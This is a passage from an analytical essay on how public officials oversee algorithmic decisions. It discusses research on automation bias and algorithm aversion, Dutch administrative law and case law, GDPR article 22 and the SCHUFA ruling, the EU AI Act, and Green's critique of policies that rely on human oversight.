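When the results for algorithmic and human advice are combined, citizens dismissed the low-scoring teacher in 12.3% of cases if she had a Moroccan surname and in 8.6% if she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that people follow advice selectively, whether it comes from an algorithm or from humans. However, the evidence that this applies to algorithms is thin. The overall difference is significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in just the expected direction, and nearly all of it comes from participants who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who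 thought an algorithm had produced it, the gap was one percentage point. The difference between the algorithm and consultant gaps could be due to chance, so the experiment also does not show that algorithms make people less selective.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite some support from real decisions. In Stevenson's 2018 study of bail cases in Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a low risk score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

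Unlike the citizens, the civil servants were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan surname. Among all 1,345 civil servants, 4.8% followed a low score from an algorithm and 8.6% followed one from consultants. The survey went out a few weeks after the cabinet had resigned over the childcare benefits affair, in which a model had scored people on nationality. When the researchers asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of the participants mentioned the affair. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the rates were similar, at 6.9% for the algorithm and 8.8% for the consultants.

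Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the affair had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and more wary of algorithms. They also consider that participants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, particularly in a survey by a panel with links to the government. The figures for participants who did not know about public algorithms support the first explanation, but only for distrust of algorithms. They are of little help in explaining the surname results, since someone can want to look fair without knowing anything about algorithms. The experiment also can't show how long any added alertness lasts.

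Participants in all three experiments could easily disagree with the score. The contradictory evidence appeared right next to it, so the experiments tested whether people disregard such evidence, but not whether they would look for it. Participants had to dismiss someone in any case, so an override took no extra work. They also decided only once. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that people may defer more after long experience with a system that performs well, which is the situation of an official whose model is right in 99 of 100 cases.

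A more recent experiment did find too much deference, but only in one direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 for a pupil's exercise. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved an 8, and others one that deserved a 2. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. The researchers attributed the 5 either to a colleague or to an AI system.

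When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from AI ended up 1.6 points from the right mark on average, compared with 1.4 points for those who thought it came from a colleague. In the researchers' regression, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to how able and responsible the teachers thought the AI was, but this is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings, which were lower on average for the AI than for the human colleague. The result matches what happened in Allegheny County, where screeners were worse at recognising risk scores that were too high than scores that were too low. If officials behave the same way, the errors they miss will tend to be the ones that hurt the citizen.

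The researchers checked that their invented errors resembled those of a current language model, but the teachers had a simpler task than checking a text drafted by such a model, because they could find the error by counting correct answers. If a draft decision leaves out that the applicant was in hospital, the official can discover the omission only by going back to the file, and a well-written draft gives her little reason to do so. An agency that introduces such drafts should worry more about officials failing to search the file than about them failing to believe contrary evidence.

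The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a model from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. They used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" model used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

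Next, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Some had no model, some had the fair one, and some had the generic one. The researchers warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how the person they chose had performed, and most would have earned more by always following either model.

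The professionals followed neither model very often. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. Without a model, they had favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals were averse to algorithms and did not show automation bias. The 55% figure fits that conclusion, but the professionals rejected much of the advice without rejecting the discriminatory part, so frequent overrides don't guarantee that people override the right outputs.

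### What an override costs the official

An official may notice an error and trust her own judgement, yet still decide that correcting it is not worth the time. If she handles 20 cases in an eight-hour day, she has 24 minutes for each. In the earlier example, she doubted 565 of 10,000 outputs, or slightly more than one a day. If she spends another half hour on each of these, she loses the time for more than one other case every day. If she must also give a written reason to override the model but not to confirm its output, disagreeing takes even more work.

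The risk of blame also discourages officials from overriding the model. An official who follows a wrong output shares the blame with the people who built the model, the manager who bought it, and colleagues who would have done the same. Often nobody discovers the mistake, because the citizen does not object. But if she overrides a correct output, she alone is responsible for the decision.

Even moderate worry about herself can have a large effect on an official's decision. In the earlier example of a €300 benefit, it was worth overriding a recommendation to stop whenever the chance that it was wrong exceeded 11%. Suppose a mistaken override brings her five times as much blame as following a wrong output. If she considers only the blame, she will not override until she is at least 83% sure that the output is wrong. When she puts that chance between 11% and 83%, following the output is safest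 for her but bad for the family and the public.

Most of the evidence for this account is indirect, such as signs that American bail judges used recommendations to protect themselves from blame. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed some of the professionals in their study afterwards. They saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines, even where their own view of fairness differed. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a related idea from earlier research, that an automated aid can act as a "moral buffer", making people feel less responsible for a decision when the machine seems to be in charge. An official who no longer regards the decision as hers need not fear blame for it.

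Fear of blame can also lead officials to depart from the model's output. After the childcare benefits affair, a Dutch civil servant had good reason to fear that following an algorithm would look worse than ignoring it. A child-protection worker may fear closing a file far more than opening one, whatever the score. An agency therefore has to find out which mistakes its officials have seen colleagues get into trouble for.

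Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people shows how an agency can remove most of the pressure to correct a wrong output. From 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on the information society, job centre staff interviewed people with the help of a computer. The system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8, and the total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, counts 8 pieces of information from the registration and 15 from the interview. When the counsellor asked for the main obstacle to finding work, the system offered 22 possible answers. It put 2% of the unemployed in the first profile, 65% in the second, and 33% in the third.

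Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argue in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling shut large numbers of unemployed people out of support and deprived them of a right of appeal. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) add that people officially had to consent to profiling, but lost their status as unemployed if they refused. Counsellors were therefore the main protection against a wrong profile. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) examine how counsellors oversaw the algorithm.

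A counsellor in this system had little to gain from changing a profile. If she confirmed a wrong one, the person could not appeal, so no higher authority would ask her to explain it. If she changed it, she replaced a calculation that the ministry had introduced nationwide with her own judgement. She also had little basis for a change unless she had listened to more than the form required, because someone whose main obstacle was missing from the list of 22 still had to fit one of the answers. A right of appeal would have given counsellors a reason to get the profile right the first time, so it would also have helped people who never used it.

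Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the cost of motivating people to check an AI carefully rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. To see why, suppose that checking one output properly takes effort worth €5 to an official, and that her employer pays her for every error she finds. If one output in ten is wrong, a reward of €50 per error makes checking worthwhile. If one in a hundred is wrong, the reward has to be €500, and if one in a thousand is wrong, €5,000. Few public agencies would pay that much, and an official who could earn it would be tempted to report correct outputs as errors.

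Rewards can partly offset the effect of rarity. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned them a larger reward than common ones did. But when rarity and reward had opposite effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

### Distrust after a visible mistake

Some officials reject outputs they should follow. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, and seeing an algorithm make a mistake can cause it. The Dutch civil servants were only about half as likely to follow the fictional teacher score when it came from an algorithm, even though they had not seen that score fail. The algorithm that had failed was a different one, used by a different organisation for a different purpose.

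An official can learn very little about a model's accuracy from one mistake. If a model is right in 99% of cases, an official who handles 100 cases a week has a 63% chance of meeting at least one error in her first week. She would be wrong to conclude from one error that a supplier who promised 99% had exaggerated. At a promised accuracy of 99.9%, the chance would be about 10%, so an error would give her some reason for suspicion but no proof.

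Officials can learn a great deal about similar cases from one mistake, however. An official who understood why HMRC's matching had failed for Maria should have stopped trusting the travel records for everyone in Belfast who came home through Dublin, but she had no reason to trust them less for someone who flew in and out of Manchester. Algorithm aversion is a mistake because it leads people to distrust all outputs, including those the fault cannot affect. An official who never learns the cause of an error can hardly do better, since she doesn't know which outputs it might affect.

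Distrust can also build up gradually. In Stevenson's Kentucky study, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc summarise it, judges released more defendants immediately after the state made risk scores mandatory, but most of that increase disappeared within a few years. The judges may have had good reasons, but an agency that evaluated such a model only in its first months would have misjudged how people used it.

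The same official may rely on a model too much when deciding how carefully to check a file, and too little when making the decision. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants checked facts online with the help of AI predictions. They gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was, but they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An official with a doubtful file might similarly skip the phone call and then override the model on a hunch.

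This combination may explain why experiments give such different impressions. Those that measure how far people adjust their answers towards the AI's will find aversion, while those that measure how long people look at the file may find complacency. A manager who responds to the aversion by urging staff to trust the model more could easily make the complacency worse.

### What a low override rate can mean

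Managers can easily count how often officials depart from the output. If four agencies each process 10,000 outputs and override 50 of them, all four have an override rate of 0.5%.

| Agency | Wrong outputs | Justified overrides | Mistaken overrides | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 500 | 50 | 0 | 450 |
| D | 100 | 5 | 45 | 140 |

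In agency A, everything works. In agency B, officials miss half of the errors, perhaps because errors are so rare. In agency C, the model is much worse than anyone thinks, and officials either defer to it or do not dare to contradict it. In agency D, officials override the wrong files, and the agency would have made fewer mistakes if they had overridden none. The table also leaves out exceptions, where a correct output has an unacceptable result, so even agency A may have failed some people.

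A higher rate of departure from the output would be just as ambiguous. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected the model's recommendation almost half the time, yet EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The override rate also misses officials who adjust what they enter until the system gives the result they want. If a Polish counsellor had done this with the 22 answers, the statistics would have shown her agreeing with the computer.

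The causes leave different traces. An official who misses errors because they are rare should notice more of them in a batch that contains many. One with automation bias should find the fault if she judges the file before she sees the output. If an official can say informally which of last week's decisions were wrong, she noticed the errors, and the agency should look at what discouraged her from overriding the output. Selective adherence should show up as officials accepting the same score more readily for one group than for another, although real differences between the files can produce that pattern too. With algorithm aversion, overrides should increase after a publicised failure, including in cases that the failure could not have affected. Several of these causes may affect the same official at once.

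Even if counsellors had confirmed every profile the Polish profiling algorithm produced, their agreement would not have shown that the profiles were right. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) examined how the algorithm was built. They found that its designers had defined the central variable incorrectly and had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses.

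## What the law allows and requires of the official

Polish counsellors had the power to change a profile, though they had little reason to use it. A Dutch official who wants to spare someone the result of a rule may not have that power. Whether she does depends mostly on who made the rule and how much choice its wording leaves. European law also requires a person to make some decisions, and an official who merely confirms the model's outputs may not meet that requirement.

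### Finding room in the rule

An official needs no special power to correct an error. The General Administrative Law Act (*Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, or Awb), which covers the decisions of nearly all Dutch public bodies, requires agencies to gather the relevant facts before deciding. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), an overview of Dutch law on automated decisions, explains that lawmakers wrote the Act's principles mainly with human decision-makers in mind, but courts apply them to automated decisions too. An official who sees that the software has misread a payslip must therefore correct the output.

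An exception needs a basis in law, which is easiest to find when a statute provides that the agency *may* do something, such as reclaim a benefit. The agency then has to weigh the interests involved, and article 3:4 of the Act limits the outcome. *Verruimde toepassing van het evenredigheidsbeginsel* (2024), an article in a Dutch journal on tax procedure, quotes the rule that the harmful consequences of a decision for interested parties may not be disproportionate to the aims it serves. If the agency were allowed but not required to reclaim the €2,080 from the woman whose mother bought her groceries, the official would have to ask what reclaiming it would achieve. If the aim is to reserve welfare for people without other means, a warning and a request to report the groceries in future might be enough. Article 3:4 also protects other interested parties, such as a neighbour who loses her daylight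 because an official made an exception for someone's building permit.

Agencies often settle such choices in advance through policy rules, such as always reclaiming the full amount, and designers then build these rules into the software. Under article 4:84, the agency must depart from its own policy rule if special circumstances would make the consequences disproportionate to the rule's aims. Until 2016, the Council of State did not count circumstances that the agency had already considered when it wrote the rule, so an agency could defeat a good appeal by showing that it had foreseen the problem. The Council dropped that restriction in 2016. An official should therefore find out whether the strict result on her screen comes from a statute. The €3,000 threshold in the childcare benefits affair, for example, came from a work process.

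If the statute requires the agency to act, the official has to look for a hardship clause. The usual Dutch formula permits departure from a provision when applying it would lead to "an injustice of overriding nature". The clause may give this power to someone other than the official handling the case. Under the general tax statute it belongs to the minister, so an inspector who finds a result unjust has to pass the case to someone who may act on the minister's behalf. In social security, agencies often have to reclaim money unless there are "urgent reasons" not to. Courts long held that this exception applied only if the repayment itself would have unacceptable consequences for the person. In April 2024 the Centrale Raad van Beroep, the highest court for most social security cases, adopted a broader reading, under which the agency must also consider how the debt arose, including any mistakes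 of its own, and whether reclaiming the money is proportionate.

Hardship clauses of this kind work only in the citizen's favour. An official who thinks a rule treats someone too generously can't use such a clause to refuse what the statute grants.

The benefit that the man applied for nine days late after a stroke may have no hardship clause. If the deadline is in a government decree or a ministerial regulation, a court that hears his appeal can also review the decree or regulation itself, which Verboeket and van den Brink call incidental review. The court can then disregard the deadline if its effect on him is disproportionate. If parliament put the deadline in an Act, the court has much less power to do this. Under the constitution, Dutch judges may not review whether an Act is constitutional, and the Supreme Court held in 1989 that they may not test Acts against general legal principles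 either. They can make an exception only for special circumstances that parliament did not take into account, as the Council of State confirmed on 1 March 2023.

His appeal would then depend on whether parliament had considered cases like his. If the minister told parliament that illness would be no excuse, the man will probably lose, however harsh the result. If nobody mentioned people who were physically unable to apply, he has a chance. An official could use the same argument to accept his application without waiting for a court, but she would be setting aside an Act based on her own reading of parliamentary papers. Few officials would dare to, and an agency can reasonably want its lawyers to look first. In some cases the official will have no lawful way to change an unacceptable result and can only report it to the people who can change the Act.

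### What Harderwijk changed

An official also has to consider how a court would review her decision. For decades Dutch administrative courts asked only whether an agency could reasonably have weighed the interests as it did, which was an easy test to meet. The Council of State abandoned this test on 2 February 2022, in a case about the Harderwijk mayor's order to close a home because of drugs. Depending on the arguments in the appeal, a court now asks whether the measure is suitable for its aim, whether a milder one would have been enough, and whether the result is balanced for the person concerned. It examines the decision more closely if the consequences are serious or affect fundamental rights.

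It is hard to see how reclaiming a whole year's childcare benefit over a missing signature could pass such a test. But Harderwijk alone would not have protected the parents, because a court can't ask whether an agency used its discretion proportionately if it believes that the agency had none. The mayor could choose whether to close the home, whereas the Council of State had long upheld the tax authorities' all-or-nothing approach to childcare benefits. *Verruimde toepassing van het evenredigheidsbeginsel* names this as the problem that led to the affair.

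When the official has a choice, she needs reasons for following the output as well as for departing from it. "The system calculated this" does not explain why a milder measure would have failed. She, or someone in the agency, must also be able to explain the calculation. The Council of State addressed this in two cases, in 2017 and 2018, about AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on nature reserves. Verboeket and van den Brink summarise the case law as requiring an authority to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind an automated decision fully, promptly and on its own initiative. Otherwise the decision becomes a "black box" that the citizen cannot effectively challenge.

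### Plans to change the Act

After the childcare benefits affair, the government drafted a bill to strengthen the safeguards in the Awb, the *Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb*. Its preamble includes "the human dimension" among the reasons for the change. The law firm VBK's *Wetsvoorstel 'Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb' in consultatie* (2024) lists more maatwerk among the bill's aims, along with better service and easier ways to settle disputes. According to the *Wet versterking waarborgfunctie Awb Memorie van toelichting*, the government's explanation of the draft, the changes concern proportionality and a new principle that public bodies should serve the citizen. Schulinck, which publishes legal information for municipalities, notes that agencies would also have to give understandable reasons and consider whether they can settle an objection informally. It supports these changes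 but doubts that they will achieve their aims.

The public consultation ended in the summer of 2024, and the bill has made little visible progress since. In a Tweede Kamer debate in June 2026, a member complained that parliament had been waiting for the bill for years, although it is now in the coalition agreement. That same month Heerma (2026), in *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, told parliament that he would revise important parts of the bill and introduce it in stages because of what agencies had said they could manage, but he gave no date. For now, officials have to rely on the discretion the existing Act gives them.

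The government is developing rules on algorithmic decisions separately. It consulted the public through its *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht*, and the interior ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) summarises the sixteen responses. One group of academics proposed requiring agencies that use an algorithm to explain in plain language which data and decision rules they applied. The association of Dutch municipalities asked for clear limits instead of open norms that agencies and courts would still have to define. That request is understandable, but maatwerk depends on open norms such as "disproportionate", which can help the man in hospital because nobody has listed in advance what it covers.

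The cabinet agreed in that letter that more was needed, and announced meetings and research. It promised parliament further news in October 2026 about a possible change to the Awb (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, 2026).

### When a computer may decide alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or otherwise significantly affects them. The EU's Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a statute permits with suitable safeguards.

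The Dutch legislature has used that last exception broadly. Under article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR, public bodies may let a computer decide as long as the decision is not based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person. Whether a selection counts as profiling depends more on its purpose than on the technique. *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), gives the example of selecting people by an amount of money. An agency that picks out everyone above a certain amount because they tend to carry more risk is profiling them, but not if it picks them out because the law sets a different rate for them. An agency that flags 1% of applications as risky has also profiled the other 99%, because it has classified them as low risk.

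The government justified the exemption by arguing that a person adds nothing where the law leaves little or no room for judgement, as with child benefit. This argument does not account for hardship clauses. A rule that leaves no choice in almost every case may still have an exception for people it hits unreasonably hard, and a computer that applies only the rule will never apply the exception.

Article 40 leaves each agency to devise its own safeguards. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers this invalid under EU law, because the legislature can't leave citizens' protection to the body whose power that protection is supposed to limit. The safeguards therefore have to come from other legislation, usually the Awb. Before making many unfavourable decisions, an agency must ask for the person's views, which it can't do in a fully automated process. It may skip this step for financial decisions,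 but only if it can fully undo the harm of a mistake afterwards.

In the authority's view, the software must therefore detect when that is doubtful. An unexpected bill that is large for someone's income may force them to take irreversible steps, so the system should hold the decision until they have had a chance to respond. It should also pass a file to an official if the agency may have relevant information that the software can't take into account. If the late applicant's hospital letter is already in the agency's files, the software can't simply compare two dates and reject him. And if the agency automatically looks for mistakes that cost it money, it should also look for mistakes that cost the citizen money. These requirements don't give everyone a right to have a person decide their case, but even a lawful automated process must be able to refer cases to an official.

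### SCHUFA and the score that everyone follows

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person would have no protection at the stage that matters, since the bank usually can't explain how the score came about. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. When someone who had been refused a loan asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. Agencies often make a similar argument, that their model decides nothing because an official has the last word.

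The ruling creates a difficulty for an agency whose model is right in 99 of 100 cases, because careful officials will nearly always follow the model's output, and so will officials who click "confirm" without reading anything. A court would therefore have to examine how officials reach their decisions, not only how often they depart from the output.

In the Netherlands the ruling cast doubt on risk selection by public bodies. A member of the Tweede Kamer reported in a 2024 debate that the state's own lawyer now considered opaque risk profiles without a basis in legislation most likely illegal. The state secretary for taxation then asked Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens for its view, and the answer, in October 2024, was more accommodating. An agency may use automated risk selection without a specific statute if it meets five conditions:

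1. It has investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
2. It regularly checks whether discrimination occurs all the same.
3. The selection has consequences for the person only after meaningful human intervention.
4. The selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
5. The person can find out about the selection.

An ordinary check or a request for more information is not normally a significant effect, even if it takes up someone's time. An unannounced home visit that a computer has in effect ordered does count as one, as does a risk label that the agency automatically shares with other public bodies. The authority also draws on two judgments of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal about drivers for Uber and Ola, another taxi platform. The software's decisions in those cases affected the drivers' income or involved serious accusations that could lead to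 the loss of their licence, and it mattered that such decisions kept recurring. A taxpayer could likewise be significantly affected if the same rule selected them for a full check every year, though a single check would not be enough.

### When intervention counts

The third condition depends on the word "meaningful". According to the authority's advice, the official must step in before the selection has consequences and must be able to judge whether it was justified in this case. To do that, she needs to know how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision. The process in the childcare benefits affair would have failed both requirements. Parents' payments stopped before anyone had looked at the file, and the official who later looked at it knew that the score was high but not why.

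The authority holds that an agency may not select people using criteria that nobody can properly examine, such as the weights in a neural network, because someone who suspects discrimination could not prove it. Taken literally, this would rule out many models that learn from past cases, however accurate they are.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens published guidance on meaningful intervention in July 2025. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) describes the guidance's four parts, which give questions and examples on people, technology and design, process, and governance. Under these headings, an agency might ask whether the official can judge the case, whether her screen shows what she needs, whether she sees the file in time to change the outcome, and whether management checks that any of this works. Purely symbolic intervention does not count. The official must contribute meaningfully to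 the decision, and time pressure or an unclear system can prevent that. The guidance does not cover what counts as a "decision" or as a significant effect.

The European data protection authorities had already adopted a similar standard in 2018. Their guidelines require the person who oversees a decision to have the authority and competence to change it, and to consider all the relevant data. If an agency's work instructions give an official no discretion to depart from the output, she has no authority to change anything, however well she understands the model. Her confirmation then shouldn't count as human intervention.

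All these standards describe the conditions in which the official works, but they don't require evidence that she notices wrong outputs. An agency could train its staff, give them enough time and show them every relevant document, and the staff might still miss most errors because errors are so rare.

### The test applied to tax returns

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens uses income tax as an example. The tax administration runs every return through selection rules. This is profiling, because many of the rules rest on general assumptions, such as that people who have just bought their first home often make mistakes. If no rule selects a return, the computer issues an assessment based on the return itself. The authority considers this lawful because the profiling did not influence the amount. If a rule does select the return, an official checks at least whether the assumption holds for this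 taxpayer, so the assessment is no longer solely automated. The authority's one reservation is that the official must know precisely how the selection rule works.

This division is sensible, but the answer depends on a fact about the official that people outside the agency cannot easily check. The authority did not investigate actual practice for its advice. It has since had a multi-year supervision arrangement with the tax administration that covers risk selection, and the government expects it to clarify the standards further.

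The government's own evidence is weaker. In 2025 two research firms asked several public bodies how they select files by risk. According to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, these bodies said that an employee always handles the substance of a selected file before anyone takes a decision with legal effects. The ministry concludes that there is always meaningful human intervention. That doesn't follow, because the employee may not know how the selection works or may have too little time to disagree with it. The ministry acknowledges that the study was limited and that its findings do not hold for public bodies in general. The bodies also said that their decisions do not mention the risk selection, so it is hard to see how they meet the fifth condition.

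A court just as readily accepted an agency's account in a case about OB Negatief, a model that the tax administration uses to select VAT returns that claim a refund. According to the trade publication Accountancy Vanmorgen, the administration receives about 2.6 million such returns a year and can't check them all by hand. The model selected a return from a small bookkeeping and tax firm. An employee looked at the return and saw reasons for a wider investigation, and the tax administration then audited five years of accounts. The firm received additional assessments totalling more than €64,000, with fines of 25% over several years.

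The company relied on SCHUFA and argued that the selection was an unlawful automated decision. It also pointed out that the model had not been in the government's public register of algorithms at the time. The tax inspector replied that the model only makes a first selection and that an authorised employee decides, after an investigation, whether to correct anything. In 2026 the court sided with the inspector. It saw no reason to doubt his description of the model, because the company had made only general claims without concrete facts. It also held that the company had no right to more information about the signals and criteria behind the selection.

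The outcome is probably right. An employee reviewed the return before the audit, and the tax assessments rested on the company's accounts, where the auditors found that it had deducted VAT on private spending. The reasoning is less satisfactory. The court expected the company to provide concrete facts about the model but denied it information that might have contained them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens would make the answer depend on whether the employee understood why the model had selected this return, and the quoted reasoning does not address that. The GDPR protects people and the claimant was a company, so the ruling is an uncertain guide to what a court would require if a model had selected, say, a parent on childcare benefit.

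### The European AI Act

The GDPR applies to the decision, and the EU's AI Act also applies to the design of the system behind it. Under article 14, the maker of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case. A public body that uses such a system must assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

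The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. But the Act does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules written by people. The Dutch childcare risk model would probably be covered, because developers derived it from old applications. The Universal Credit calculation that counted some people's wages twice did a great deal of harm, but it probably would not be covered.

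These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that came into force in July 2026, part of the "digital omnibus" package, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Until then, whether an official may ignore a score depends on national law and the GDPR.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing article 22 of the GDPR in a separate part of the omnibus. The proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. A company could then regard an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal would matter less for public bodies, because a decision made without consent or a contract would still need a basis in legislation with suitable safeguards.

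### Green's objection

Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies are mistaken. He collected 41 laws, bills and official guidelines from around the world that give people a role in overseeing government algorithms. Twenty of them, including the GDPR, restrict decisions made solely by automated means. Others stress that officials must remain free to depart from the output, or require their involvement to be meaningful.

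He first objects that nearly all of these policies assume abilities that people do not have. He reviews research on how people use algorithms and concludes that they can't reliably perform any of the oversight tasks the policies give them. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and when they refer to research, they usually express doubts, especially about people relying too much on the output. Article 14 of the AI Act is open to the same criticism, because it requires a system that lets people remain aware of automation bias, but someone who is aware of the bias can still miss an error.

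His second objection follows from the first. If oversight doesn't work but the law treats it as a safeguard, it makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. The agency can adopt it without misgivings, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

Green wants the main check on government algorithms to happen at the level of the institution, before an agency uses them for important decisions. He would neither ban algorithms from government nor leave decisions to them. The agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable at all. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency could not use it, even with an official overseeing it. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would have to show evidence that this oversight works and that the algorithm improves the officials'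 decisions. It would have to publish the justification and could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

The Dutch material supports Green's second objection from 2022. In the OB Negatief case, having an employee involved after the selection helped the tax administration defend a model that the court barely examined. The ministry likewise treated the fact that someone handles each file as proof of meaningful intervention.

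The first objection is too broad. It applies to the American bail judges, who mostly had only a report to go on, but not to the call screeners in Allegheny County or the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial, who had information that the model lacked. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that oversight fails when the official has nothing to add to the output. Green's demand for evidence still applies, and it is more useful with this narrower claim because an agency can test whether its own officials have something to add.

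Green also pays less attention to exceptions, which tests against known errors cannot assess. An approval body that accepted only measurable improvements could conclude that officials add nothing and leave the agency with no one to use the hardship clause. Green would presumably not want this, since he holds that public decisions should respond to individual circumstances, but his procedure would need a separate question about who may make exceptions and on what grounds.

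Institutional review has its own weaknesses. It happens before the agency uses the system, when nobody yet knows about the dented number plate or the mother who will fly home through Dublin. Public approval can also make a flawed system look acceptable, perhaps more so than a junior official's signature would. Agencies do not always do the work that review requires, either. Verboeket and van den Brink cite the Netherlands Court of Audit, which found in 2024 that public bodies had made no impact assessment for most of the AI systems they reported, including a third of the high-risk ones. Registration in the Dutch algorithm register is still voluntary.

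The Dutch bill *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, drafted by members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, is a step toward what Green proposes. It would subject the government's risk-profiling algorithms to both a qualitative and a quantitative test to prevent discrimination. Green would want the agency to test the officials as well. When a model is right in 99 of 100 cases, testing the officials may reveal more, since the model will probably pass its own test.

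## Designing the handling of a single case

Whether officials pass such a test depends partly on how the agency hands them the file. They need to receive the files in which a mistake is likely or would be serious, notice any mistake, and be able to correct it. In a hypothetical case, a man moves into a rented flat and applies to his municipality for a benefit of €300 a month for people on a low income. The previous tenant never reported that she had left, so the population register still lists her at the address. The software adds her salary to his, gets a total above the income limit and recommends a refusal.

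### Which files go to an official

The municipality first has to decide whether the software or an official handles the file. Under a simple routing rule, the software grants standard applications on its own and sends a file to an official if the proposed decision is unfavourable, the model's confidence is low, or the file is unusual in some way.

Favourable decisions get lighter treatment because a mistaken refusal usually does more harm than a mistaken grant. But the municipality has to define "favourable" strictly. An applicant who asks for €300 and gets €180 has been partly refused, so that file should go to an official. A grant can also turn into a debt, as it did for parents in the childcare benefits affair when the tax authorities reclaimed their advances. A municipality that pays without checking the file should be prepared to bear the loss if the mistake was its own.

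Low confidence will not catch every unusual file, since a model can give a high confidence score to a case unlike any it was trained on. The municipality therefore also needs to check for signs such as an empty field, an amount far outside the normal range, conflicting entries in two registers, or an attached letter from the applicant. It should also send an official any file whose outcome depends on an open legal term. Smuha (2024), in *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, gives the example of Belgian migration law, which lets migrants in the country apply for a residence permit if "exceptional circumstances" justify it. If a programmer lists those circumstances in advance, the system will exclude any that nobody foresaw.

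A useful side effect of routing is that errors are more common in the files officials receive than in the whole caseload, so officials have less reason to expect that everything is fine. But nobody sees the errors among the automatic grants unless the municipality samples them. Officials who only get difficult files may also forget what an ordinary one looks like. And people whose files wait for an official get their money later, which is hard on someone who has just paid a deposit on a flat.

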